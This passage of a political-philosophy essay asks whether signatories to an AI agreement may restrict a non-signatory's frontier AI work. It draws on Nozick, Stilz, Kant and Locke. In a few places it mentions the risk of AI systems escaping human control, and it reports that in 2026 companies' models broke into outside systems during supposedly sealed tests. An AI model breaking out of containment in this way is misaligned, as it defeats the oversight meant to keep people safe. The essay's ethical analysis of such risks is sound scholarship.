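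Carens raises a different objection to Nozick's suitors example. When Nozick wrote, the law did not allow the woman to marry another woman, so she had less freedom to choose than the example suggests. A choice can belong entirely to one person and still be a poor one because the options are bad, as when a robber demands your money or your life. Similarly, treaty members may say that a state freely declined to join, but if they offered it a choice between a bad treaty and the loss of its chip supply, its refusal is little evidence that it had a fair chance.

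### Stilz on who may choose

Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, extends Nozick's argument from individuals to institutions and peoples. Harvard's decisions mattered a great deal to the 35,315 applicants it rejected in 2016, but they had no right to vote on admissions. If the Navajo Nation were choosing between English and Navajo for its elementary schools, outside English teachers and textbook sellers would have something to lose, but the Navajo alone should decide. These rights have limits. Harvard may not reject people because of their race, and a family may choose between piano and programming lessons for its child but may not leave the child uneducated. Stilz argues that in all these cases, who may choose depends on an independent account of rights and the limits justice puts on them, not on who is affected.

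She then distinguishes two readings of the principle. The substantive reading requires decision-makers to take affected people's interests into account and aim for a fair balance among them. The procedural reading requires that those people have actual influence over the decision, such as a vote. Nearly every moral theory accepts the substantive reading, so it adds little. The procedural reading makes the principle distinctive, but Stilz points out that a vote can produce an unfair balance. For example, Peruvians, who outnumber Bolivians, could outvote them on pollution that blows into Bolivia.

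The reversal does not fit either reading well. The procedural reading gives the people at risk a vote, but they might be outvoted. The substantive reading comes closer, because a fair balance of everyone's interests might rule out the holdout's work. But it leaves the balancing to the holdout, and a government with a national AI project is unlikely to judge it neutrally. Premise 3 is supposed to give other people a claim that does not depend on the holdout's verdict.

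Stilz also explains why outsiders should be slow to overrule a people. You are not more autonomous at dinner with friends when the whole table votes on what you will eat. A group governs itself when its members share a commitment to acting together and to certain ways of deciding things, even if they often disagree with the results. Stilz would rather have her department choose its own new colleagues than have the dean impose a candidate, even the one she preferred. The people of a holdout could likewise object to foreigners setting their AI policy, even if the foreigners would set it more wisely. On Stilz's account, they can make this objection without living in a democracy, but only if they formed their commitments freely. A government that had hidden the project from its people would find it hard to make the objection on their behalf.

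Stilz defends self-determination, but she holds that no people is entitled to make decisions that "significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights". She thinks that some outside body must regulate decisions which do this across borders. She also holds that a people can have a duty to help form global institutions when basic justice depends on its cooperation, as with climate change. A leading critic of the all-affected principle therefore accepts most of what the reversal requires. A holdout could point out that its work has not harmed anybody and may never do so, but Stilz's limit also covers threats, and it would be strange to say that a serious chance of killing people does not threaten their right to life.

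### Choosing a spouse or polluting a neighbour

A holdout's frontier AI work could affect others in two ways. The holdout might take customers from the members' companies or attract their best engineers. These losses could be large, but they resemble those of a rejected suitor, who loses the hope of something that was never his. The risk that the holdout's systems escape human control and kill people is more like factory pollution, which takes away clean air that people downwind already had. A claim to limit the work would cover only what makes it dangerous, so members who used the agreement to hold back a commercial rival would be going beyond that claim.

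A nuclear reactor is a closer comparison than pollution, because pollution does damage every day, while a reactor or a dangerous AI system may never do any. Sweden built a reactor at Barsebäck on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the plant, and Arrhenius thinks the Danes would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. But Sweden's parliament chose the site, and the Danes had hardly any influence over that choice, the safety rules or the later decision to close the plant.

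Choosing that site was not like choosing whom to marry, but it is not obvious that the Danes had a right to stop Sweden from running a reactor. They might have had a right only to strict safety standards, which Sweden could have met. A holdout may say that it too can run its laboratories safely. But engineers understand fairly well how reactors fail, whereas in 2026 the AI companies' own models broke into outside systems during tests the companies thought they had sealed off. The worst outcome from AI is also much worse than the worst from a reactor.

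A researcher in the holdout might object that her work consists of thinking, writing and publishing, and Stilz counts free expression and the choice of an occupation among the rights that outsiders may not vote away. This is a good objection to a general ban on AI research but a weak one to a limit on enormous training runs, which have more in common with operating a reactor than with writing a paper. But as Finke argued, better algorithms would keep improving AI systems even under a cap on training, so a limit that respected researchers' freedom would leave some of the danger in place.

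Arrhenius counts people as affected if they have something at stake in the choice between the available options, which includes people who stand to gain. A patient in another country whom the holdout's AI might cure would then be affected by any decision to limit the work, and would want it to continue. Lagerspetz avoids this result by holding that only harms create a claim to take part. Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, asks whether being affected for the better should count in the same way as being affected for the worse. If it should, the world's say over the holdout would be divided between people who fear the project and people who hope to benefit from it.

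This matters less if the claim is to protection. The patient's hope of a cure could then help the holdout justify a small risk, but the patient has no right to have the holdout build the system. Nor would that hope justify every danger to the rest of the world.

### Domination and usurpation

Gray thinks that both sides in this debate focus too much on effects. His version of the principle, which he and Fung outline in their introduction, starts from relationships of power. Suppose that the United States is about to pass a law allowing heavy pollution to flow into Canada. Canadians would have a good case for some part in that decision. If the government then drops the law, it can still pass it whenever it likes, which Gray thinks was the problem from the start. But no Canadian is affected any longer, so their case would seem to disappear if it rested on effects.

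Gray identifies two complaints that people in such a position can have. One is domination, the exposure to another's arbitrary power that Maheshwari and Nyholm saw in risky technologies. The other is usurpation, when somebody else makes a decision that was yours to make or to share in as an equal. Gray's example is a benevolent technocrat who follows every rule and serves people's interests perfectly. Her decisions are never arbitrary, and the people might well have put her in charge if asked, but they can still complain of usurpation because nobody asked them.

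Gray has an answer to the suitors example, since a rejected suitor can still run his own life. But Gray also needs an account of which freedoms people ought to have and which decisions are theirs, because otherwise he could not tell when anyone has lost them. Stilz could fairly say that this is an account of rights.

A holdout can easily end up in the position of the United States in the example. It might have enough chips for a very dangerous training run, consider it for a year and announce that it will not go ahead. People abroad would be safer, but only until the government changed its mind. On Gray's view, they could still complain of domination. A promise would not remove the complaint, because the holdout could break it, but a limit that the holdout cannot lift by itself, with inspectors who would notice a breach, might. Gray does not think that domination always calls for a vote,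 and secure protections may be enough. This complaint therefore supports premise 3 better than the ordinary version of the principle does.

If members could tighten the holdout's limit whenever they chose, they would be replacing its arbitrary power with their own. A remedy for domination would therefore have to bind members as well.

The charge of usurpation fits the holdout less well, because a holdout does not claim to act for anyone abroad, whereas the technocrat decides on behalf of the people she governs. Someone could reply that everybody should have an equal say in whether humanity creates superintelligence, and that a state which simply builds it has decided for us all. That complaint seems reasonable, but a limit set by the members would not satisfy it. Gray holds that only full and equal inclusion can put usurpation right, especially when people have no realistic way to leave,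 and nobody can leave the planet. The members resemble the technocrat more than the holdout does, since they could design an excellent cap, in everyone's interest, without asking most of the world.

Gray's two complaints thus lead to different remedies. Someone who objects mainly to domination will want secure limits on dangerous work, whoever does it. Someone who objects mainly to usurpation will want an inclusive body, and will be as suspicious of the members as of the holdout. This may explain how people who start from the same principle can reach either the reversal or its rival.

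### What is wrong with being affected

All of this assumes that something is wrong when a decision affects people who had no part in it. Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, argues that those who use the principle to defend global democracy never properly specify what the wrong is. Where such a situation does seem wrong, Miklosi thinks inequality fully explains it, without any appeal to exclusion. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, also ask why being affected should give anyone a right to take part.

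Miklosi's diagnosis is plausible for trade. A poor country that has to live with a rich one's tariffs has a real grievance, while two equally strong countries that raise tariffs on each other only have a dispute. But the diagnosis would help the members very little in the case of AI. If they include the United States and China, they are much stronger than any holdout and can hardly complain that it has put them in an inferior position. Countries with no frontier AI of their own could make that complaint, but against the members as well as the holdout.

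But inequality does not explain what is wrong with endangering people. Suppose two neighbours are equal in wealth and influence, and one starts keeping explosives in their shared cellar. The other can object without showing that anyone has treated her as an inferior or claiming a general right to a say in what her neighbour does at home. Even if Miklosi is right about the all-affected principle, the neighbour's objection still stands, and so does the world's objection to a dangerous AI project.

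Lagerspetz worries about a million voters overruling the thousand who are affected. If people should have a say because they are affected, it seems to follow that unaffected people should not have one. According to Fung and Gray, Jennifer Rubenstein calls this the "exclusive face" of the principle. Members who relied on the principle would therefore need to show that each restriction they wanted concerned a danger to people outside the holdout, and a general dislike of its AI policy would not count.

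Lagerspetz keeps a weaker version of the principle, in which people whose lives a decision significantly affects have, other things being equal, a right to be heard. Depending on the setting, this could include a right to information and consultation, to complain or sue, or to demand that the decision-makers reconsider. Lagerspetz lives in Finland and may be more affected by some American decisions than by Finnish ones. He does not think this entitles him to take part in American politics, though the US government may have a duty to take his interests into account. If a state owed people abroad no more than this, it could meet its obligations by consulting them well and then start the training run.

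### The duty not to endanger others

People abroad would still have a complaint about the danger after that consultation. The reversal therefore seems to rest mainly on a duty not to endanger others, and less on the all-affected principle. Premise 2 could then say that people have a right not to face significant risk without a good enough justification, which is close to Hansson's view. Premise 3 would need little further argument, because a right against being endangered is already a claim that others limit their dangerous conduct. International law has a related duty between states, the no-harm rule. None of this shows that anyone may enforce the claim by force or pressure.

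If the argument rests instead on a duty not to endanger others, it applies to members and excluded states as much as to holdouts.

The holdout can still complain that the members never consulted it. If the members' argument rested only on the all-affected principle, they could reply that the holdout never consulted them either. But if their claim is to safety, the two complaints are different and both may be correct. The holdout may be endangering the world, and the members may have written rules that affect its people without giving them any part in the process.

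The principle is still useful because Nozick's division between forbidden acts and free choices does not clearly cover risk, and people disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Carens suggests that the principle works best when the bounds of what is permissible are fairly clear and the question is who should choose within them. A world vote could not justify imposing a one in ten chance of extinction on those who voted against it, or banning harmless research. Between those extremes, somebody has to set the limit, and the principle can help determine who should.

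Stilz considers a similar suggestion, that everyone affected should have the authority to decide what freedoms peoples and individuals have. She replies that such an authority would have to respect basic rights, including the right of peoples to govern themselves. If a world democracy abolished the Navajo Nation's self-government, the Navajo would have no reason to obey. Her reply limits what the authority may decide, but it still allows a shared decision about how much risk one country may impose on the others.

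## Nozick and Kant on making an outsider stop or join

A holdout might concede that it has a duty not to endanger people abroad but deny that anyone may force it to comply, since it never signed the agreement. According to Premise 4, others may limit its work anyway. Robert Nozick and Immanuel Kant valued independence highly, yet both argued that people may sometimes constrain a dangerous outsider without its consent. But they attached conditions that a group of powerful states might find inconvenient.

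### Why Nozick would forbid some risks

Nozick begins with a world without government, where people have rights and may defend them. He wanted to answer anarchists, who hold that every state violates somebody's rights. The philosopher Eric Mack notes that the preface to Nozick's book recounts a long conversation in the late 1960s with one such anarchist, the economist Murray Rothbard.

Nozick concludes that in such a world people may prohibit some harmful acts even when the attacker is willing to pay full compensation afterwards. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* gives several reasons. One is that no payment can make up for some injuries, probably including death. Another is that people would live in fear of being attacked. If you heard that a man had slipped, broken his arm and collected $2,000, you might think he had done well out of it. But if somebody told you that he might break your arm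 next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. Other people would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them, because nobody had attacked them.

Both reasons apply to a risk of extinction, but a risk is harder to deal with than a certain injury. Nozick considers drawing a line at some level of expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But in his tradition, stealing even a penny violates a person's rights. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is an expected harm of one cent, so imposing it would violate rights too. That brings back the problem of paralysis, and Nozick admits that he has no principled place to put the line.

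Nozick is more definite about when a danger justifies force. Suppose that country Y is growing stronger, and neutral experts see a 5 percent chance that it will eventually attack country X. Nozick thinks X may not go to war to stop this. But he thinks X may attack if Y has built a new weapon with a 5 percent chance of conquering X and has started the countdown. The probability is the same, but in the first case Y would have to make a further wrong decision before anyone suffered, and in the second it would not.

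If the worry is that a holdout's government will one day use AI to attack its neighbours, its AI work is like ordinary arming, and Nozick would tell the neighbours to wait. If the worry is that a system will escape human control during training or testing, the harm could happen without any further decision by the government, so Nozick would allow others to act. His argument therefore supports limits on work that could cause a catastrophe by accident much better than it supports limits on a rival's growing power.

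It also suggests that members may not forcibly prevent a holdout from acquiring chips, which it might use to forecast the weather, unless the purchase is a planned step towards a dangerous training run. Members could object that they may be unable to stop the run once it starts. Nozick considers this kind of objection and thinks defenders may have to hold back even if it leaves them weaker later. That is hard enough to accept about an ordinary war, and harder when the danger is to everybody. (Members that simply decline to sell the holdout their own chips need no such argument, for the reasons Nozick gave about suitors and borrowed buses.)

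### The epileptic driver

An epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive, they may prevent no accident, and they make it hard for him to live normally in a society built around cars. Nozick concludes that they may still forbid it, but only if they compensate him for the disadvantage, because they gain the extra safety.

Nozick holds that others may have a right to forbid the driving provided they compensate the driver. This is his reply to the objection that either they have a right to forbid it, and so owe nothing, or they have no such right, and should not forbid it.

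The others owe the epileptic only the difference between the cost of his taxis and what running a car would have cost him. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using a cheap but dangerous process. At first Nozick explains the difference by saying that nearly everyone drives, while few people play Russian roulette. But almost any act is normal under some description. Roulette is a dangerous way of "having fun", and the manufacturer's process is a dangerous way of "earning a living".

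Nozick therefore argues that those who forbid an act because it might cause harm must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. Someone who loses his only way of earning a living is at a disadvantage in this sense, whereas a manufacturer who loses his most profitable method but has other good ones is not. Perhaps others should compensate the person who loses his living even if his method was unusual. Nozick thinks the requirement also discourages pointless bans, since people who would gain little safety from a ban will not want to pay for it.

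The description problem is common in arguments about AI. A holdout will call a large training run an investment in technology, and its critics will compare it to Russian roulette. Asking how badly off the limit would leave the holdout's people avoids some of that dispute.

### Independents and the dominant agency

Nozick mainly applies these ideas to justice. He argues that without a government, people would pay private agencies to protect them, and one agency would come to dominate each territory. A few "independents" would stay out and keep punishing wrongdoers themselves. If one of them decides who is guilty by reading tea leaves, Nozick thinks the agency may stop him from punishing its clients, although he never agreed to its rules. This holds even if he punishes someone only once in ten years and nobody lives in fear of him.

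The agency may stop an independent from punishing its client even if the client is guilty. Punishing people violates their rights unless they are guilty, and Nozick holds that someone who knows this may not punish until he has established their guilt from the best feasible position. An independent who relies on tea leaves has not done so. A holdout's training run could be wrong for the same reason. If releasing or even training a system would violate people's rights unless it is safe, a developer may not go ahead without doing its best to find out whether it is, even if the system turns out to be harmless. Häggström also puts the burden of showing safety on developers, but Nozick reaches this conclusion from a theory that starts with a strong presumption in favour of liberty.

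Nozick says the agency must tolerate methods of justice that are only slightly riskier than its own, because every method makes some mistakes and people disagree about which mistakes are worse. It also may not punish an independent just because he did not get its approval first. Nobody has a right to be judged only by methods he has approved, since a criminal could then escape justice by approving of no court. But people have a right to see evidence that a method is reliable, and they may resist until they see it. Applied to AI, this would let members demand evidence of safety from a holdout and stop work far more dangerous than their own. They could not require the holdout to get a licence from them, or forbid its work because its precautions were slightly worse.

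The agency also has no special right, only the rights its clients already had and passed on to it. An independent would be just as entitled to stop the agency if the agency's courts were unreliable, but he is too weak. The agency, being the strongest, "acts correctly by its own lights". Nozick expects it to think highly of its own methods and poorly of everyone else's. He accepts that might determines which prohibitions people actually have to obey, though he doesn't think might makes right.

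Under Nozick's argument, if members may stop a reckless holdout, a holdout may stop reckless members, and Barbados may stop either. After the break-ins of 2026, any government could say that laboratories in the United States had proved unreliable. Members therefore have no better claim than these other states. They may act if they are right about the danger, but the argument provides no one to judge whether they are.

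### Rothbard's objection

Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, replied to Nozick that the idea of risk is far too loose to justify force, since everybody's conduct worries somebody. If fear of what a person might do is enough, the state could lock up any group with a high crime rate, and Nozick's minimal state would soon have no limits. Rothbard would allow force only against someone engaged in an overt act of aggression.

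Nozick could reply that his theory has more limits than this suggests. It does not let people restrain somebody merely because he may later decide to commit a crime. People must also tolerate risks similar to those they impose on others, and compensate those they restrain. Nozick remarks that a state wanting to detain dangerous people who have committed no crime might have to house them in something like a resort hotel, and that this would leave little room for such detention.

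The better reply is that Rothbard needs a threshold too. Pointing a gun with one bullet in six chambers at someone is surely an overt act, but Rothbard would have to say whether it still is with one bullet in 100,000 chambers. His rule also works badly for a system that could escape control, because the first overt harm might come when it is too late to stop the system.

This reply does not fully answer the objection. Nozick cannot say how much risk is too much, and in his theory the strongest party would in practice decide. A government that wanted to hold back a commercial rival could call the rival's AI work reckless, much as Rothbard feared. Members could answer the objection only by publishing a risk threshold and applying it to their own laboratories.

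Rothbard also objected, in a passage that Mises Daily reprints, that Nozick defends the state by imagining one that arose without wronging anybody, but no actual state arose that way. Members have the mixed history of great powers, so they could not claim, as Nozick's agency can, that they became dominant without wronging anybody.

### What members would owe for forgone AI

If Nozick is right, members may have to compensate a holdout as a condition of restricting it. How much they owe depends mostly on whether they have stopped developing AI themselves.

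If everyone has stopped, the normal situation is a world without new frontier AI, so stopping does not put the holdout at a disadvantage relative to other countries. Its people lose whatever benefits the next systems would have brought, but so do the members' people. A poor holdout might reply that it needed those benefits, such as new medicines, more than rich members did. That seems fair, but it is a reason to help every poor country, including those that signed.

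If members go on training under a cap while forbidding the holdout to do the same, its hospitals, schools and companies could fall behind theirs. Members would then owe it compensation, which they could provide in kind, as Nozick suggests, by giving it access to their systems. As a made-up example, suppose the holdout would have spent $10 billion on its own project and equivalent access costs $14 billion. Members would owe the difference, about $4 billion. If the holdout could afford that difference without hardship, they might owe it only the chance to buy access on ordinary terms.

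Members would not owe the holdout the prestige of having built the most powerful system, the profits of selling it, or whatever price it could extract for stopping. Nozick compares paying someone not to harm you with paying a blackmailer for silence, because in both cases you gain nothing you would not have had if the person you paid had never existed. Someone who gives up a real plan can ask for what he loses by giving it up, but someone who invents a plan in order to be paid for dropping it loses nothing. A government that announced a training run in the hope of being paid to cancel it could not demand compensation.

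Security is more difficult. An independent who may no longer punish the agency's clients has lost his means of deterring them from wronging him, so Nozick concludes that the agency must protect him against them. A holdout might similarly want frontier AI as a defence against cyberattacks by members that already have it. Money would not replace that defence, so members would have to offer protection against themselves, perhaps by letting the holdout's inspectors into their laboratories.

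A holdout differs from the epileptic, who both bears the loss and receives the payment. A holdout's government would receive the money, while the people who lost most might be patients who never see any of it. Access to medicines or AI services would reach those patients more reliably than a transfer to the treasury.

### Dangers that exist only in total

Some activities are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Nozick imagines many independents, people outside any protective agency, each of whose methods adds only a little risk. Others may prohibit the combined activity, but he can't see who has the right to choose which independents may continue. A protective agency has only the rights its clients had separately, and none of them had a right to make that choice.

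If the independents agreed among themselves to cut back, each would have a reason to stay out and carry on as before while the others kept the total at a safe level. A holdout is in a very similar position. Nozick asks on what grounds the others could prohibit the activity of the one who stays out, rather than one of their own, even if that activity would raise the total above the safe level.

Members might answer that the holdout is a free rider. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a principle of fairness, on which people who restrain themselves in a fair cooperative scheme have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Nozick rejects it. In his example, your neighbours start a public address system and assign each of the 365 adults in the area one day to run it. You have occasionally opened your window and enjoyed the music. After 138 days your turn comes, and Nozick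 thinks you have no duty to give up the day, since you never agreed and would rather have had neither the music nor the work.

Hart's principle looks stronger for AI than for music, because most people want to avoid extinction more than they want entertainment. But a holdout could still say it would have preferred a different scheme, with a higher cap or a larger share for poorer countries. Nozick also allows that someone may refuse to join a worthwhile venture in order to draw attention to a better one.

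The argument from self-defence therefore works best when the holdout's project is too dangerous on its own. If several projects each carry a tolerable risk but their combined risk is intolerable, Nozick gives members no right to decide that theirs should continue and the holdout's should stop. Somebody would need authority to divide the permitted risk among the projects, and Kant's theory is largely about how people can come to have such a common authority.

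### Kant's lawless neighbour

Kant thinks a neighbour can threaten me before doing anything. When people live near each other without common laws or a judge, nobody has assurance that others will respect their rights. Kant writes in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that such people "already harm one another by being near one another" (translated by Kleingeld in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*). I may therefore require my neighbour either to enter a legal order with me or to leave me alone. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant adds that I need not wait for an attack before insisting on this.

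Kant does not assume that the neighbour is wicked. Kleingeld notes that he thought even "good-natured and justice-loving" people need a state, presumably because they too have prejudices and see their disputes from one side. So while Nozick lets me act on my own judgement of the danger if I am right, Kant thinks relying on private judgement is part of what is wrong with lawlessness, and the neighbour has the same claim against me.

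Kant says that reason requires states, too, to give up their lawless freedom and form a "state of states". On Kleingeld's account, he thought in the 1780s that states could force each other into one. Katz (2018), in *Kant's 'Bund'*, disputes this and reads the earlier federation as voluntary. By 1795 Kant denied that states could force each other to join. He wrote that they already have a legal constitution inside their borders and so "have outgrown the coercion of others", and he proposed a voluntary league instead.

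Most commentators have seen this as a retreat. Kant says that states do not want to join a state of states, and he appears to settle for what they will accept. This is odd for a philosopher who rejected the excuse that something is right in theory but useless in practice.

Kleingeld argues that the states' unwillingness matters for a better reason. In Kant's view, even a bad state is an improvement for individuals leaving a lawless condition, because they had no public law before, whereas the citizens of existing states already have it. If the strongest state could force the others into a union, it would set the terms and might destroy rights that the citizens of a weaker state had secured. Even if it governed well, those citizens would be living under laws they had not given themselves. People under a despot may want to get rid of him without wanting to join their liberators' union. On this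 reading, Kant keeps the world federation as an ideal but wants states to enter it willingly, and although they have a duty to join a league for peace, nobody may force them to.

*The Rights of States, the Rule of Law, and Coercion* (2014) agrees with Kleingeld that Kant opposed war as a means to peace. It reads her as saying that he did so because paternalism is wrong, and it rejects that explanation. It also objects that she leaves out the broader question of when one state may coerce another at all. For AI, that question is more urgent than whether a state may be forced to join a treaty, because members may not care whether a holdout signs if it gives up its dangerous training runs.

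The philosopher Thomas Carson thinks Kant should have accepted forcing states to join. Kleingeld quotes his suggestion that the great powers, or the nuclear powers, could agree on a world state and then compel everyone else to join. She thinks this shows the danger of compulsion, because the citizens of the other countries would lose their political autonomy. A treaty that the United States and China wrote and then imposed on everyone else would also take away political autonomy, though on a smaller scale.

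### Stopping without joining

Kant allows states to resist a dangerous neighbour. *Perpetual Peace* would ban states from paying for wars with unlimited borrowing. Borrowing is a domestic policy, but it makes war easier, and the eventual bankruptcy would harm innocent states, which are therefore "justified in allying themselves against such a state and its measures". The *Doctrine of Right* also allows threatened states to unite against an enemy whose declared policy, if everyone followed it, would make peace impossible. They may take away its power to act on that policy but not divide up its territory.

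A holdout that claims a right to build anything it likes, whatever the danger to others, comes fairly close to having such a policy. If every state followed it, no limit on AI could last. So there is a reasonable Kantian case for letting members combine to stop the dangerous work, but a strong one against letting them force the holdout to join. This treats the holdout much like the lawless neighbour, who could always choose to keep away, because a state can give up frontier AI even though it cannot leave the planet.

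A limit on training runs also takes much less from a people than absorption into a federation would. They would still write their own criminal law and run their own schools. The difference would shrink if enforcing the limit required foreign inspectors in every data centre, or if the economy came to depend so heavily on AI that a cap amounted to control of the economy.

Under Kant's argument, members could not treat the holdout as the only lawless party. The agreement gives members common rules among themselves, but they share no judge with the holdout, and each side threatens the other. The holdout may also demand a shared order, and a text that members have already finished does not provide one. An excluded state could turn the argument entirely against the members, since it is asking for the common order that Kant says they should enter.

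Kant's remedy is also slow. His league would be a permanent congress where states could take their disputes for arbitration, but it would have no power to enforce the result. Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 that states would honour such a treaty only until one of them had both the will and the power to break it. Kleingeld replies that arbitration can still prevent or shorten some wars, and that each period of peace gives states time to improve their laws and come to trust common principles. Kant expected this to take a long time, with wars along the way. That plan is reasonable if humanity survives its failures, but much less so for superintelligence, where a single failure could end humanity. Nozick's permission to act in self-defence has a clear advantage in that case.

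Members could act on that permission and still begin to build what Kant wanted. If they stopped a dangerous project and also let the holdout's inspectors into their own laboratories, they would provide part of the compensation that Nozick requires, and the two sides would have their first shared institution.

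## Who may act for the people at risk

Under Premise 5, if others may stop a holdout's dangerous work without its consent, the job falls to members of the agreement. They act for everyone at risk, although most of those people never asked them to.

### Complaining, deciding and enforcing

Suppose the neighbour who stores explosives lives in a block of flats. Everybody in the building has standing to complain, including a guest staying for the week. If the residents' association can ban explosives, each resident also has standing to share in that decision, though the guest probably does not. But neither the complaint nor the vote entitles the family upstairs to break down the man's door and carry the explosives away. The police may do that, because the law authorises them, a judge signs the warrant, and they answer to a court if they get it wrong. An officer may live across the city and be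 in no danger from the explosives, so her standing to enforce does not come from being at risk.

Suppose there are no police. Most people would let the family break in if a fuse were burning. They would be less sure if the family only thought an explosion likely within ten years, or if it kept explosives of its own. No world police force can close a laboratory, so the members of an AI agreement would be in roughly the family's position. The risk gives them, like everyone else, standing to complain, but they need a further reason to think they have the right to enforce a limit.

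### Locke on enforcement without a government

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that where there is no government, anyone may enforce the moral law against harming others. People without a common authority over them are in what he called a state of nature, but they still have to obey this law. The law would be useless if nobody could enforce it. Since nobody in a state of nature has authority over anybody else, everyone may do whatever any one person may do to enforce it.

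Locke expected readers to find this strange, so he asked them how a king could have the right to punish a foreigner. The king's laws get their authority from his own subjects and have none over a stranger. Locke concluded that the king must be using a power that every person has.

He held that anyone may punish an offender, but only the injured person may claim compensation or waive it. So if a holdout's system did damage in Kenya, members might be entitled to act against the holdout, but they could not settle Kenya's claim to compensation on its behalf.

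On Locke's account, members need no appointment, which deals with the worry that nobody made them humanity's guardians. But they would act as any state might, not as the world's representatives, and could do no more than "reparation and restraint" require. Locke's right is a right against offenders, so it would cover a holdout that has hurt nobody only if endangering people is already a wrong.

Locke himself raised the objection that if everyone may enforce the law of nature, people will be judges in their own cases, favouring themselves and their friends and punishing others too harshly. He accepted this and thought government was the proper remedy. But he argued that people without a government are still better off than under an absolute monarch, who also judges his own case but answers to nobody. In a state of nature, whoever judges wrongly "is answerable for it to the rest of mankind".

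Later in the book, Locke adds that people are also careless about cases that are not their own. Members might show both faults, by being severe with a holdout whose companies compete with theirs and relaxed about an ally's laboratory that mostly endangers other people. On Locke's view, a treaty would not solve this, because rulers remain in a state of nature towards each other even when they are "in league". A large group of members with different interests might judge more fairly than one government alone, but they would all still have a stake in the case.

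### The symmetry objection

A worthwhile agreement would include the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. If frontier AI work puts people everywhere at risk, these two members did so first and to a greater degree than any holdout. Premises 1 to 3 would then give Brazil a claim against the United States before anybody had much of a claim against a holdout. On both Locke's and Nozick's views, Brazil may also enforce its claim, though it lacks the power to do so.

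Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The system treats the great powers alike and does not depend on any of them having a special right to act. But it protects only states that can carry out sabotage, and most of the people at risk live in states that cannot.

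How much the symmetry objection damages the members' case depends on what they have done about their own laboratories.

If members have stopped their own AI development, the objection is much weaker. Someone who has cleared the explosives out of his own flat can reasonably ask his neighbour to do the same. But members would still have their trained models, chips and engineers, and could start again. Locke held that a victim's right to fight an aggressor lasts until the aggressor offers peace on terms that repair past wrongs and "secure the innocent for the future". By that standard, members would have to let outsiders check that they had stopped, and make it hard for themselves to restart.

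If members have only slowed down, they can ask a holdout to accept the same cap, but hardly a lower one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the members' capped work carries a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, and that a holdout working above the cap adds one percentage point. Members may object to the extra point. A country with no frontier AI may object to it too, but it may also object to the members' own work, which adds twice as much risk. If members cut that risk from 10 percent, they deserve credit, but this does not entitle them to decide that 2 percent is acceptable for everybody else.

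Members might instead keep a monopoly, building without limit while stopping everyone else. They could argue that two projects are safer than five, since each project adds a chance of an accident and rivals tend to hurry one another. This may well be true, and it is a reason to have fewer projects, but it does not explain why the remaining ones should be theirs. They might say their companies are the most competent, but after the 2026 break-ins by American companies' models, outsiders need not take their word for it.

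Members' failure to stop their own AI development does not make a holdout's work acceptable. If two neighbours both store explosives, each wrongs the rest of the building, and neither is excused because the other does the same. A hypocrite may be a poor person to condemn his neighbour, but he may still put out the neighbour's burning fuse. So members who have not stopped would keep a right to act in an emergency, but they would have much less right to impose rules, and other states could reasonably refuse to help them do so.

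### When the holdout disputes the risk

A holdout may sincerely believe that its work is safe. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and its website addresses this problem in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* The writers imagine leaders who see a 95 percent chance that AI will bring its creator great wealth and power, and a 5 percent chance that it will kill everyone. They accept that a reckless government might go ahead on those odds, but they think the odds are badly wrong, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and building one would be suicide. If the United States, China, Russia and other powers made it clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival, the writers expect that even a leader who disagreed would not want to test them.

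That may be a good prediction about deterrence, but it does not explain why the coalition's estimate should prevail over the holdout's. This hardly matters in the example, because a leader who accepts a 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people accepts 400 million expected deaths and has no excuse even by his own estimate. The disagreement becomes serious if the holdout puts the risk at one in 10 million, or 800 expected deaths, and members put it at one in 10. Expert estimates vary so widely that the holdout could probably find respectable scientists who agree with it.

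Sincerity affects what others may do to the holdout. People who honestly misjudge a danger do not deserve punishment, so Locke's right to punish would no longer apply. But if the man in the flat honestly believes that his explosives are inert, and there is good evidence that they are not, the residents still have reason to take them away. The evidence would have to convince somebody with no stake in the dispute, since the members may be biased against a commercial rival.

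Outsiders could test for this bias by asking whether members use the same estimate for their own laboratories. A government that puts the risk from a holdout at 10 percent and the risk from its own companies at 0.1 percent may have good reasons, such as better security or a more cautious training method. But it has to give those reasons, and someone other than the members has to be able to check them.

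### Buchanan and Keohane on accountability

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) proposes a way to discipline states that judge a danger for themselves. They wrote it soon after the United States invaded Iraq to destroy weapons of mass destruction, which it had still not found nine months later. Preventive force is military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. They think that protecting basic human rights can sometimes justify it, but only under rules that hold decision-makers to account.

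A government that wanted to act would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would put its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the results afterwards. If that body found the action unjustified, the states that had acted would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If it found the action justified, the states that had opposed it could face penalties instead, and might have to help pay for reconstruction. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it could place assets in escrow beforehand, as the parties did in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. If a member blocked action in the Security Council, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own accountability procedures.

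Locke said that whoever misjudges answers to mankind, and this scheme gives mankind a way to hold them to account. Parts of it would suit an AI agreement. For example, before closing a holdout's laboratory, members could set aside money that an independent body would pay out if the members turned out to have acted unreasonably.

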